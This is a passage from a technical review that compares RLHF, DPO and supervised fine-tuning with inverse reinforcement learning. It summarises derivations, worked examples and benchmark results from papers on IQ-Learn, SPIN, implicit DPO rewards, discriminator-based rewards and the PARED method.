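Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, derived a method closely related to DPO from IRL at about the same time. They worked on simulated robots, which act over many steps. IQ-Learn had already used the fact that, for a fixed policy, each function $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward, $Q(s,a)-V(s')$. Hejna and Sadigh put that reward into the Bradley-Terry rule, which let them train $Q$ directly on comparisons without a reward network. In a one-step task there is no next state, so $V(s')$ disappears and their method reduces to DPO.

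For text, we don't even need to pretend that a response is a single step. Add up the implied rewards of all the tokens in a response:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]+V(s_0)-V(s_T)$$

If $V$ includes the drift penalty, each bracket on the right equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that token. The value of a finished text, $V(s_T)$, is zero, and $V(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so the total is the same implied reward as before. DPO applies IQ-Learn's change of variables to comparisons instead of demonstrations.

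The method worked about as well as training a separate reward network. On eight robotics tasks with human comparisons, Hejna and Sadigh count it as equal or better on six, although its average score was higher on only two. It used 20% fewer parameters, and its results varied less between runs. It also needed a penalty on large rewards, because adding a constant to every reward raises $Q$ without changing the predicted human judgments, so nothing else stops $Q$ from growing. Removing the penalty cut the score on one hopping task from 74 to 10.

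Hejna and Sadigh borrowed the mathematics of IRL and named their method after it, but they distinguish preference learning from IRL. They write that both try to model an expert's reward, but that the data differ significantly, because preference learning uses comparisons and IRL uses optimal demonstrations.

### Is supervised fine-tuning inverse reinforcement learning too?

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extends the claim to SFT. The argument starts from the divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over whole responses and the policy's:

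$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}[\log\pi_{\text{demo}}(y|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}[\log\pi(y|x)]$$

The policy appears only in the last term, which is the SFT loss, so SFT trains the policy to match the demonstrator's distribution. Maximum-entropy IRL also maximizes the probability of the demonstrations, but it can change the policy only by changing a reward. If the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough, SFT and IRL produce the same policy.

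That makes SFT equivalent to IRL as a way of matching a distribution, but no reward comes out of it. Sun's title therefore promises more than the argument delivers. (Sun calls the work preliminary notes, and it contains no experiments.)

The notes are more useful on what happens when the policy can't match the demonstrator exactly. Suppose the demonstrator gives each of two good answers 49.5% of the time and a bad answer 1% of the time, and a limited policy can either give all three equally often or give one good answer 98% of the time and the other two answers 1% each. The divergence that SFT minimizes is 0.36 for the first policy and 1.59 for the second, so SFT chooses the first, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. If we swap $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ and $\pi$ in the divergence, the values become 0.91 and 0.63, which favors the second policy. SFT heavily penalizes a policy for missing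 any answer the demonstrator gives, whereas the swapped version penalizes it for giving answers the demonstrator rarely gives.

The swapped version needs the demonstrator's probabilities, which we usually don't have. A discriminator can instead estimate the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the policy's, which leads to adversarial imitation. Sun recommends SFT for tasks with a narrow range of right answers, and adversarial imitation for open-ended tasks, especially with few demonstrations. That recommendation needs to be tested experimentally, partly because adversarial training has a long record of instability on text.

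### RLHF as imitation of the preferred responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the claim in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, where they argue that RLHF implicitly imitates the preferred responses in the comparison data.

Their derivation takes the preferred responses as demonstrations and fits the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$ to them. For each preferred response, the loss is

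$$-r(x,y_w)+\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

This is the maximum-entropy IRL objective with $\beta=1$. Xiao and colleagues then replace the reference policy with one that outputs $y_w$ half the time and $y_l$ the other half. The sum over all texts shrinks to two terms, and the loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant. They describe the reinforcement learning stage as compressing the fitted policy into an ordinary language model, and say that the trained policy equals the distribution of preferred responses at the optimum.

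We can test this on the three-response example. Out of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 620 contain two different responses. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry rule prefer A in about 105 of these, B in 251 and C in 264. A policy that imitated the preferred responses would therefore write A, B and C with probabilities of 0.17, 0.40 and 0.43, while RLHF on the same comparisons gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Maximum-entropy IRL on the preferred responses, with the real reference policy, would infer reward gaps of 1.38 between A and B and 0.46 between B and C, while the Bradley-Terry rule recovers the true gaps of 1 and 1.

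The argument fails when it replaces the reference policy. B often wins because it is often compared with A, which the reference policy writes half the time. IRL on the preferred responses treats B's frequent wins as a sign of quality, while the Bradley-Terry rule also accounts for which response B beat.

Xiao and colleagues' own results also suggest that DPO does not simply imitate the preferred responses. The probability of those responses fell during DPO training, whereas imitation would have raised it. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the policy makes both less likely. For example, if the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ drops to −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. When GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts, it also chose the DPO policy's summaries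 over the dataset's preferred ones 58% of the time. A perfect copy would have tied, though sampling at a low temperature could explain some of the difference.

The claim does hold if each preferred response comes from a demonstrator and each rejected one comes separately from the reference policy. If we repeat the calculation for Olmo 3's pairs with the reference policy in place of the weak model, the implied reward is $r=\log(\pi_{\text{demo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is the maximum-entropy IRL reward, and at $\beta=1$ the best policy for it is the demonstrator's. Xiao and colleagues assume this kind of sampling to show that DPO is a special case of their framework. But in ordinary comparison data, both responses come from the same source and the judge sorts them. In the example, A makes up 64% of the rejected responses, although the reference policy writes it only 50% of the time.

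### The judge as demonstrator

RLHF is more convincing as a form of IRL if we treat the judge as the demonstrator. The judge's task is to pick one of two responses, and those choices are the behaviour to explain.

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry rule from a demonstrator who chooses among all possible texts according to the maximum-entropy formula. If the demonstrator has only two options, the probability of choosing $y_w$ is its original probability divided by the sum of the two options' original probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry rule when all texts are equally likely before reward is taken into account. So fitting a reward model to comparisons is maximum-entropy IRL on a demonstrator with two options.

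Reward modelling takes much less computation than IRL on text because the constant $Z$ has two terms instead of $10^{94}$, and estimating it doesn't require sampling from a policy.

It also shows how judging differs from writing. A judge with the true rewards of our example picks C over A 88% of the time. A demonstrator with the same rewards who could write only A or C would write C just 75% of the time, because the reference policy gives A a higher probability than C. Unlike the judge's choices, the writer's choices reflect what comes easily as well as what the writer values.

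*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) rightly describes RLHF as closely related to IRL because both learn rewards. But IRL checks a candidate reward by testing whether optimizing it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. RLHF checks only whether the reward model predicts the judges' choices between outputs, which can be done before policy training starts. If the policy later learns to produce text that scores well but that people dislike, the reward model stays wrong until someone collects new comparisons, whereas IRL would start to correct the reward at the next update.

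Sun adds that the Bradley-Terry rule is a strong assumption. Chess ratings use a similar rule, but chess has few players and many games, whereas a comparison dataset has nearly as many responses as comparisons. Some prompts are also harder to judge than others. If judges are twice as erratic on a legal question as on a joke, a reward gap of 2 that produces an 88% preference on the joke should produce only 73% on the legal question, but the standard loss uses the 88% figure for both. A discriminator doesn't rely on this rule because it learns from who wrote a response, not from judgments of it.

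### One objective for demonstrations and comparisons

If RLHF were already IRL, adding IRL to it should change nothing. Li and colleagues combined the two in a single objective:

$$\max_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}[\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ must be the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$, and $w$ sets how much the demonstrations count. The demonstration term alone gives the IRL problem that Zeng and colleagues formulated for language models. With $w=0$, the policy drops out of the objective, so a developer can fit the reward first and train the policy afterwards, as in RLHF. RLHF is therefore the combined method without the demonstration term, which is the part that does IRL.

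The two terms also update the reward differently. The demonstration term uses the maximum-entropy gradient, which depends on what the current policy writes, while the comparison term depends only on the stored pairs. Li and colleagues alternate between a round of reinforcement learning and a reward update that uses both terms.

In Li and colleagues' simplified analysis of how RLHF combines its two kinds of data, SFT implies a reward, which RLHF in effect adds to the reward learned from comparisons. Suppose the SFT model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. RLHF with the true rewards and $\beta=1$ then gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The combined method behaves more like an average of the two sources, weighted by how much data each provides. Demonstrations alone would give C a probability of 0.53, and comparisons alone, with all texts equally likely at the start, would give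 it 0.67, so an average lies between the two. This makes the combined method less sensitive to a small, noisy set of comparisons. The drawback, which they don't stress, is that many demonstrations will keep the policy close to the demonstrator even when the comparisons favour something better.

They first trained policies of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on a public dataset of conversations, using 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations and the remaining data as comparisons. An independent reward model scored the combined method above RLHF, whichever starting model they used, and the policy stayed closer to that starting model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons, and report higher scores than the alternatives on six benchmarks. Their learned reward also ranked responses more accurately than one fitted to comparisons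 alone, especially on reasoning.

These results suggest that demonstrations contain information about the reward that RLHF doesn't use, but they don't establish how much. In the smaller experiments, the "demonstrations" were model-written responses that had already won a comparison, and another reward model produced the scores. At 7 billion parameters, the model that Li and colleagues label as RLHF is Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers trained with DPO.

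### How good is the reward inside a DPO model?

IRL produces a reward that a developer can reuse. DPO also produces one implicitly, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which anyone with both the trained and reference models can compute for any response. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this implicit reward is as good as an explicit one computed by an extra output layer on the same network.

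They trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss. The table gives the average share of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%. UltraFeedback covers general chat, and RewardMATH covers mathematics.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
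| UltraFeedback | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement to ones that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward ranked almost all of them backwards. It was right about 2% of the time, while guessing would have scored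 50%.

An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one. If training raises the probability of "agree" after "I", it lowers the probability of other words that fit there, such as "concur", so a response that says the same thing in different words can lose reward. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

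Swamy and colleagues had suggested that another reason DPO lags behind RLHF is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward can be accurate even when its model hasn't learned to write good responses. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward correctly distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly more often than the explicit reward (98.0%), yet the same model couldn't produce a single valid route.

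This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of two probabilities. If the probability of a correct route rises from 1 in a billion to 2.7 in a billion, its implicit reward rises by 1 (with $\beta=1$), but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. This difference doesn't explain why the implicit reward is less accurate.

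The opposite result is harder to explain. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit one on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A DPO model therefore contains a real reward, which is sometimes more accurate than an explicit reward model. But a developer who wants to filter or score new responses to familiar kinds of prompt would usually do better to train an explicit reward model on the same comparisons.

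### What has the reinterpretation changed?

So far it has mainly produced new training methods for research. Because they saw RLHF as imitation, Xiao and colleagues built a loss that estimates the ratio $\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ directly, where $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distribution of preferred responses. For each comparison, the loss is

$$-\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)^2$$

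With the DPO loss, a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can make up for any fall in the preferred response's. In the new loss, the rejected term can't go below zero, so pushing the rejected response down lowers the loss by at most 0.5 from its starting value. In the earlier example, where the log ratios drop to −1 and −4, the DPO loss falls but the new loss rises from −0.50 to −0.37. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 46.3% after SFT, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% with the new loss. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 28.1%, 21.8% and 32.2%, though another existing method, KTO, reached 36.6%. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's Reddit summaries to the SFT model's 75% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO. The imitation view was useful for designing a loss, even though it doesn't describe RLHF accurately.

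*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) keeps the DPO loss but changes the data, using demonstrations as the preferred responses and samples from the starting policy as the rejected ones. With data arranged this way, DPO and IRL infer the same reward. On both tasks tested, existing reward models scored this method above DPO on ordinary comparisons. SFT on only the preferred responses from the comparison data barely helped. The demonstrations and the comparison data also differed in quality, so some of the gain may come from better responses.

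*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) argues by analogy that a learned reward should improve on SFT, because IRL beats behaviour cloning by a large margin in other areas of reinforcement learning. The analogy depends mostly on compounding error, for which the evidence is much weaker in text than in robotics.

Production recipes show little sign of influence from this literature. Olmo 3's pairs of strong and weak responses closely resemble the setup in *Inverse-RLignment*, but the Olmo team took the idea from delta learning and didn't present it as inferring a reward.

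## Does a reward learned from demonstrations beat supervised fine-tuning?

Since 2024, several research groups have inferred a reward from demonstrations and compared the resulting policy with SFT on general tasks such as chat, summarization and translation. The learned reward usually helped. But most of the methods start from a model already trained with SFT or include the SFT loss in their own, so the experiments mainly show what a learned reward adds to SFT and give little evidence about whether it can replace SFT.

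### A penalty on top of SFT

Offline IQ-Learn is the cheapest of these methods, because it needs no samples from the policy. It adds to the SFT loss the square of the reward implied for each token, multiplied by $\lambda$. With $s'$ for the text $s$ plus the token $a$, and $V$ for the value of a text, this penalty is zero when

$$\log\pi(a|s)=V(s')-V(s)$$

so it ties the log-probability of each token to the change in value that the token causes. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69. The value should then fall by 0.69 when that token is added. If it stays at 2 instead, the penalty is 0.48 times $\lambda$, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the loss for this token rises from 0.69 to 0.74. The model can reduce the penalty by changing its scores at this position or at the next one. Later parts of a demonstration therefore affect how the model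 learns the earlier parts, whereas the SFT loss has a separate term for each position.

Adding up this condition over a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives $V(x)=-\log\pi(y|x)$, because a finished text has a value of zero. A prompt has only one value, so if the dataset contains two demonstrations for it, the penalties can all be zero only if the model gives both the same probability. Real training doesn't reach this point, and most datasets have one demonstration per prompt. Still, the pull towards equal probabilities may help explain why the method's clearest gains were in variety.

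Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested IQ-Learn on three sizes of T5, using GSM8K and XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They compared it with SFT, GAIL, and SFT with an entropy bonus. IQ-Learn's gains in quality were small, though clear on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Its responses also overlapped less with one another than those of SFT models. The entropy bonus was a poor substitute because it made SFT models less accurate, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the large T5 model's summaries.

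The gains were larger with longer target texts and smaller datasets. Wulfmeier and colleagues connect this to compounding error, but overfitting explains at least part of it. When trained on the smallest subsets of XSUM, the SFT model got worse as training went on, but the IQ-Learn model did not.

"Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports PaLM 2 experiments only with offline IQ-Learn, because GAIL couldn't be stabilized on those models. It compares SFT and IQ-Learn versions of Gecko, a PaLM 2 model, on Reddit summarization, GSM8K and English-to-German translation, sampling each version at a range of temperatures. Language GANs had failed this comparison. IQ-Learn did better than SFT at low temperatures on all three tasks, although SFT was as good or better in part of the range where both were less accurate. Because SFT was also sampled at low temperatures, the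 gain can't come only from sharper sampling.

The translation training set had 285 million examples. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. SFT scored 32.3 on the test set, and IQ-Learn scored between 33.7 and 35.7 across seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1. Choosing $\lambda$ on separate development data, as a developer would have to, gives 34.6, a gain of 2.3 points over SFT. For comparison, three SFT runs that differed only in a setting that should have no effect without the penalty scored 32.3, 32.8 and 32.3.

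Adding the model's own samples had barely changed accuracy, possibly because a language model can't take back a token. A small simulation supports this explanation. An agent moved along a corridor, and 10% of its moves went wrong. When it could return from a wrong turn, training on its own attempts raised its success rate by more than 11% over training on demonstrations alone. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error.

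Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the implied reward tracked text quality. They used a version of IQ-Learn that mixed in 10% of the model's own samples, summed the reward over each sampled response, and computed its rank correlation with the usual score for each task. The correlation was 0.64 with ROUGE-1 (which counts words shared with a reference summary) on Reddit summaries, 0.43 with BLEU on translation, and 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8K. For SFT models, the same calculation gave correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

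A correlation of 0.17 is weak. If between a fifth and a half of the sampled solutions were correct, the reward would have scored a correct solution above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team suspects the correlation is weak because accuracy depends only on the final answer, while the reward adds up over every token. The 0.64 is also less impressive than it looks, because ROUGE measures resemblance to the kind of summary the model trained on, so it would miss a reward's ability to recognize good summaries written in different words.

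### Which responses should a discriminator compare?

Resemblance to the demonstrations is a particular problem when the demonstrator writes very differently from the policy. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) had GPT-4 write demonstrations for prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, about 25,600 for prompts that test harmlessness and 42,700 for prompts that test helpfulness. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the first set and Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the second.

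The obvious way to learn a reward from demonstrations is to train a discriminator to tell GPT-4's responses from the starting model's. Sun and van der Schaar argue that it would rely on GPT-4's habits, such as verb choice or formatting, instead of on quality. The reward would then have to rank responses that all come from the small fine-tuned model, and if none of them shows those habits, its scores are close to random. Training the discriminator to tell GPT-4's responses from the fine-tuned model's makes this worse, because fewer differences in quality remain to learn from.

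They therefore trained the discriminator without the demonstrations, using the SFT model's responses as good examples and the initial model's responses as bad ones. Both sets of responses come from the same network, so they differ mainly in what it learned from fine-tuning.

An ideal discriminator of this kind implies a reward of $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{init}})$. If the SFT model has copied the demonstrator perfectly, maximum-entropy IRL would recover the same reward with the initial model as the reference policy and $\beta=1$, so using the copy in place of the demonstrator does not change the reward.

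The method doesn't remove habits the SFT model has picked up, though. Suppose GPT-4 opens half its answers with "Certainly", the initial model does so 1% of the time, and the SFT model copies GPT-4. The reward for that opening alone is then $\log 50$, or about 3.9. A developer could also compute the ratio directly from the two models, without a discriminator. Training a discriminator may still be worthwhile, since Razin and colleagues found that a separate reward network handled paraphrases better than a ratio of token probabilities.

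Sun and van der Schaar sampled several responses from the SFT model and kept the one this reward scored highest. They did not train a policy on the reward. Existing reward models scored the selected responses above those selected using the two discriminators trained directly on demonstrations. GPT-4 then compared the selected responses with ordinary SFT responses and with those selected using a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

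| Selected responses | Compared with | Harmlessness: won / tied / lost | Helpfulness: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from demonstrations | SFT | 68% / 15% / 18% | 93% / 4% / 3% |
| Reward from comparisons | SFT | 49% / 26% / 25% | 94% / 4% / 2% |
| Reward from demonstrations | Reward from comparisons | 42% / 35% / 23% | 32% / 30% / 38% |

The reward learned from demonstrations did better than the one learned from comparisons on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness, a good result for a method that needs no human labels. The 93% is weaker evidence of quality because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the test, so a response could win by sounding more like GPT-4.

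### Taking turns

A fixed discriminator can't adapt as the policy changes. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* and the paper by Zeng and colleagues both alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, as classical IRL does. The two papers use the same two-level objective, and Siliang Zeng and Mingyi Hong are authors on both.

The explicit version of the method in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* trains a separate reward network, taking several gradient steps on the reward before each round of policy training. The paper uses a small example to argue that this changes the model less drastically than SFT does. Suppose the starting model considers three responses to a prompt equally likely, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT would eventually give the third response all the probability. If the reward can't exceed $R$, the best IRL policy gives the third response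 a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58% when $R=\beta$, and leaves 21% for each of the others.

The protection in this example comes from the limit on the reward. With $R=5\beta$, the third response already gets 99%, and with no limit, IRL would give the same result as SFT.

The paper also trained models on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's conversation data, then measured the probabilities they assigned to preferred and rejected responses in the test set. The SFT model gave the rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones, and the IRL models did the opposite. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best reported example is a rise from 59.47% to 61.03%.

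An implicit version of the method drops the separate reward network and trains the policy to prefer demonstrations to text generated by its own past versions. This is nearly the same as SPIN, which a different group had derived without IRL. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on 200,000 conversations, using 50,000 of the model's own responses as the worse examples. After one round, SPIN performed about as well on the leaderboard as DPO with 62,000 new comparisons, and after a second round it did better on most of the tests.

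Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified SPIN has the same average update as SFT, which makes this gain look puzzling. But the real method uses a logistic loss, which gives less weight to demonstrations that the model already separates well from its own text. Unlike SFT, it therefore concentrates on the demonstrations that the model doesn't yet separate well.

Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN themselves and compared it with IRL that keeps a separate reward network. Both methods started from another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. The table shows the average leaderboard score and the score on MT-Bench, where a language model rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

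| Model | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.0% | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 59.8% | 3.29 |
| IRL, round 1 | 61.7% | 6.33 |
| IRL, round 2 | 62.8% | 6.60 |

Another group's run of SPIN contradicts the result in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In the second round, the GSM8K score fell from 39.9% to 24.8%, and the MT-Bench score fell well below the SFT model's. The two groups started from different checkpoints, and researchers often tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, so this doesn't settle whether SPIN is unstable.

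Zeng and colleagues' gain of 2.7 points is also uneven across the six tests. Nearly two thirds of it comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 43.0% to 53.3%. The score on GSM8K rose by 1.4 points, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.6.

On RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, the learned reward's accuracy rose from 55.9% for the starting model to 69.8% after two rounds. Accuracy rose from 37% to 80% on chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning, but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, which is no better than guessing. A reward may learn little about when to refuse from conversations that mostly show helpful answers.

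In a smaller experiment on Reddit summaries, the demonstrator was a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, and the policy had 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred the policy's summaries to the demonstrator's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after IRL. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, these rates imply that the IRL policy would beat the SFT policy about 61% of the time.

### A reward with eight named features

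*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) addresses the problem of incidental cues by restricting the discriminator's inputs. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a fixed language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five give the share of the text that belongs to each of five topics, which a statistical method finds from word frequencies. The last is the response's length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights and a constant. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the discriminator assigns to the response being a demonstration.

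The policy trains on this reward with GRPO and a drift penalty, using the TRL library. As the policy changes, the discriminator refits on the policy's recent responses. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an already post-trained model with 3 billion parameters, and 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but both shared one policy. Despite the paper's title, no human wrote any of the demonstrations.

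Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with its starting model. Wiliński and colleagues gave it every pair in both orders and excluded pairs where its verdict changed with the order. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, and with Qwen using UltraFeedback prompts and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the win rates. "Direct scores" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no learned reward.

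| Method | Qwen, two audiences | Gemma, two audiences | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% | |
| SFT, then direct scores | 73.8% | 75.9% | |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% | 66.6% |

In the main experiment, PARED after SFT did best for both audiences, but its 95% interval overlaps with DPO's (83.0% to 88.2% for PARED, 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO). DPO also trained for only 250 steps on stored responses, while PARED trained for 1,250 steps on fresh ones. On Gemma, direct scores beat PARED by 14 points, which weakens the case for learning the reward from demonstrations at all. On UltraFeedback, skipping SFT worked better.

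With only 500 demonstrations, PARED without SFT reached 64.6% and SFT reached 57.9%, so the learned reward may help most when demonstrations are scarce.

When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it, the length feature led the SFT-initialized policy to write longer and longer responses. Their average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, the terms for length and squared length alone add about 2.4 to the discriminator's score over that range, enough to raise the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration from 50% to 91%. By the end, the frozen discriminator scored the policy's responses above the real demonstrations more than 90% of the time.

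Refitting the discriminator during training stopped this. Average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate against the starting model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% when the discriminator was frozen. This supports the theory that IRL has an advantage over a fixed reward model because it can correct the reward once the policy starts to exploit it.

Removing length from the features worked about as well. The frozen and refitted versions then both scored between 83% and 85%, with or without SFT first. PARED without SFT scored 84.6%, compared with 72.1% when length was included. The results with and without length come from separate rounds of judging, but they suggest that SFT mattered in the main experiment partly because the length feature caused problems.

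The discriminator ranked demonstrations above responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it had to choose the best of 16 responses from that model, Gemini preferred the discriminator's choice to a random one only 58% of the time. In a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, with and without the demonstration instructions, the discriminator's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 67.6%. Much of its success therefore came from recognizing the writer, as Sun and van der Schaar had feared, even though it used only eight features.

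After SFT, the policy's responses were already hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. Training with PARED raised the win rate but moved the responses further from the demonstrations (from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on a combined measure of the eight features). Closer imitation alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

### How far the evidence goes

On the leaderboard's tests with fixed answers, the gains over SFT were one to three percentage points. They were much larger when a language model judged the responses, but such judges tend to favour longer answers and particular styles. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and used different model families for the demonstrations, the features and the judging to reduce it. None of the headline chat results rely on human judges.

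The models were also small. The largest policies with a published size had 7 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as the larger Olmo 3 Think. Almost all of the chat demonstrations came from stronger language models. A developer with access to a stronger model can often generate more demonstrations cheaply, or use on-policy distillation if that model's probabilities are available. Most of these experiments included neither as a baseline.

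Independent replication is rare. IQ-Learn comes closest, since Cundy and Ermon reported modest gains with a related loss on Llama 2, and Wulfmeier and colleagues later found small gains with theirs on T5 and PaLM 2. For the methods that alternate between updating a reward and a policy, the main evidence comes from overlapping groups of authors, and the one re-run of a competitor's method, SPIN, failed in its second round.

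## Can demonstrations replace a verifier when models learn to reason?

RLVR needs a program that can check the answer. Nobody has written one for a grant proposal, a financial analysis or a poem, but good examples of all three exist. From late 2025, several groups therefore returned to adversarial imitation, which had failed on short texts a few years earlier. They train a policy that reasons before it answers and replace the checker with a discriminator that learns from examples of good answers.

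On arithmetic, number puzzles and school-to-university mathematics, learning from demonstrations comes close to RLVR and sometimes matches it. But these tests are easier than the fields that motivate the work, because their demonstrations also supply the correct answers. In fields without a checker, most of the evidence is that a model or a person preferred the output or mistook it for real work.

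### Why copying answers teaches no reasoning

Experts usually publish their answers without the thinking behind them, so SFT on those answers trains a policy to write the answer straight away. Bou and colleagues ran SFT on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 20,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers with correct products. The model got 0.5% of new multiplications right. The same model reached 93.8% when it reasoned first and was trained with a checker.

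In principle, copying could give credit to reasoning too. If $z$ stands for the reasoning text, the probability of an answer is

$$\pi(y|x)=\sum_z \pi(z|x)\,\pi(y|x,z)$$

and raising this sum would favour whatever reasoning leads to the expert's answer. But the sum covers every possible reasoning text, so nobody can compute it. A developer can instead sample some reasoning and reward it according to how probable it makes the expert's answer. Cai and colleagues tried this as a baseline. It was the best of the baselines that used no checker on general mathematics, but on Countdown, where the policy combines given numbers to reach a target, it scored 2.2% against 2.0% for the untrained model. They suspect that the starting model's probabilities contained too little information.

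A reward that depends only on the answer avoids the sum. Suppose the starting model works carefully 20% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, and otherwise guesses, when it is right 10% of the time. It is right 24% of the time overall, and two thirds of its right answers come from careful work. The reward treats two responses with the same answer equally, so the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps that proportion among right answers. If the reward is strong enough to make nearly every answer right, careful work rises from 20% to about 67% of responses, without any demonstrations of reasoning.

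RLVR works this way with a checker. A discriminator can have the same effect if its score rises with correctness.

### What should the discriminator read?

As the chat experiments showed, a discriminator often learns to recognize who wrote a text instead of how good it is. The recent methods differ mainly in how they prevent this, and the choice of text given to the discriminator matters a lot.

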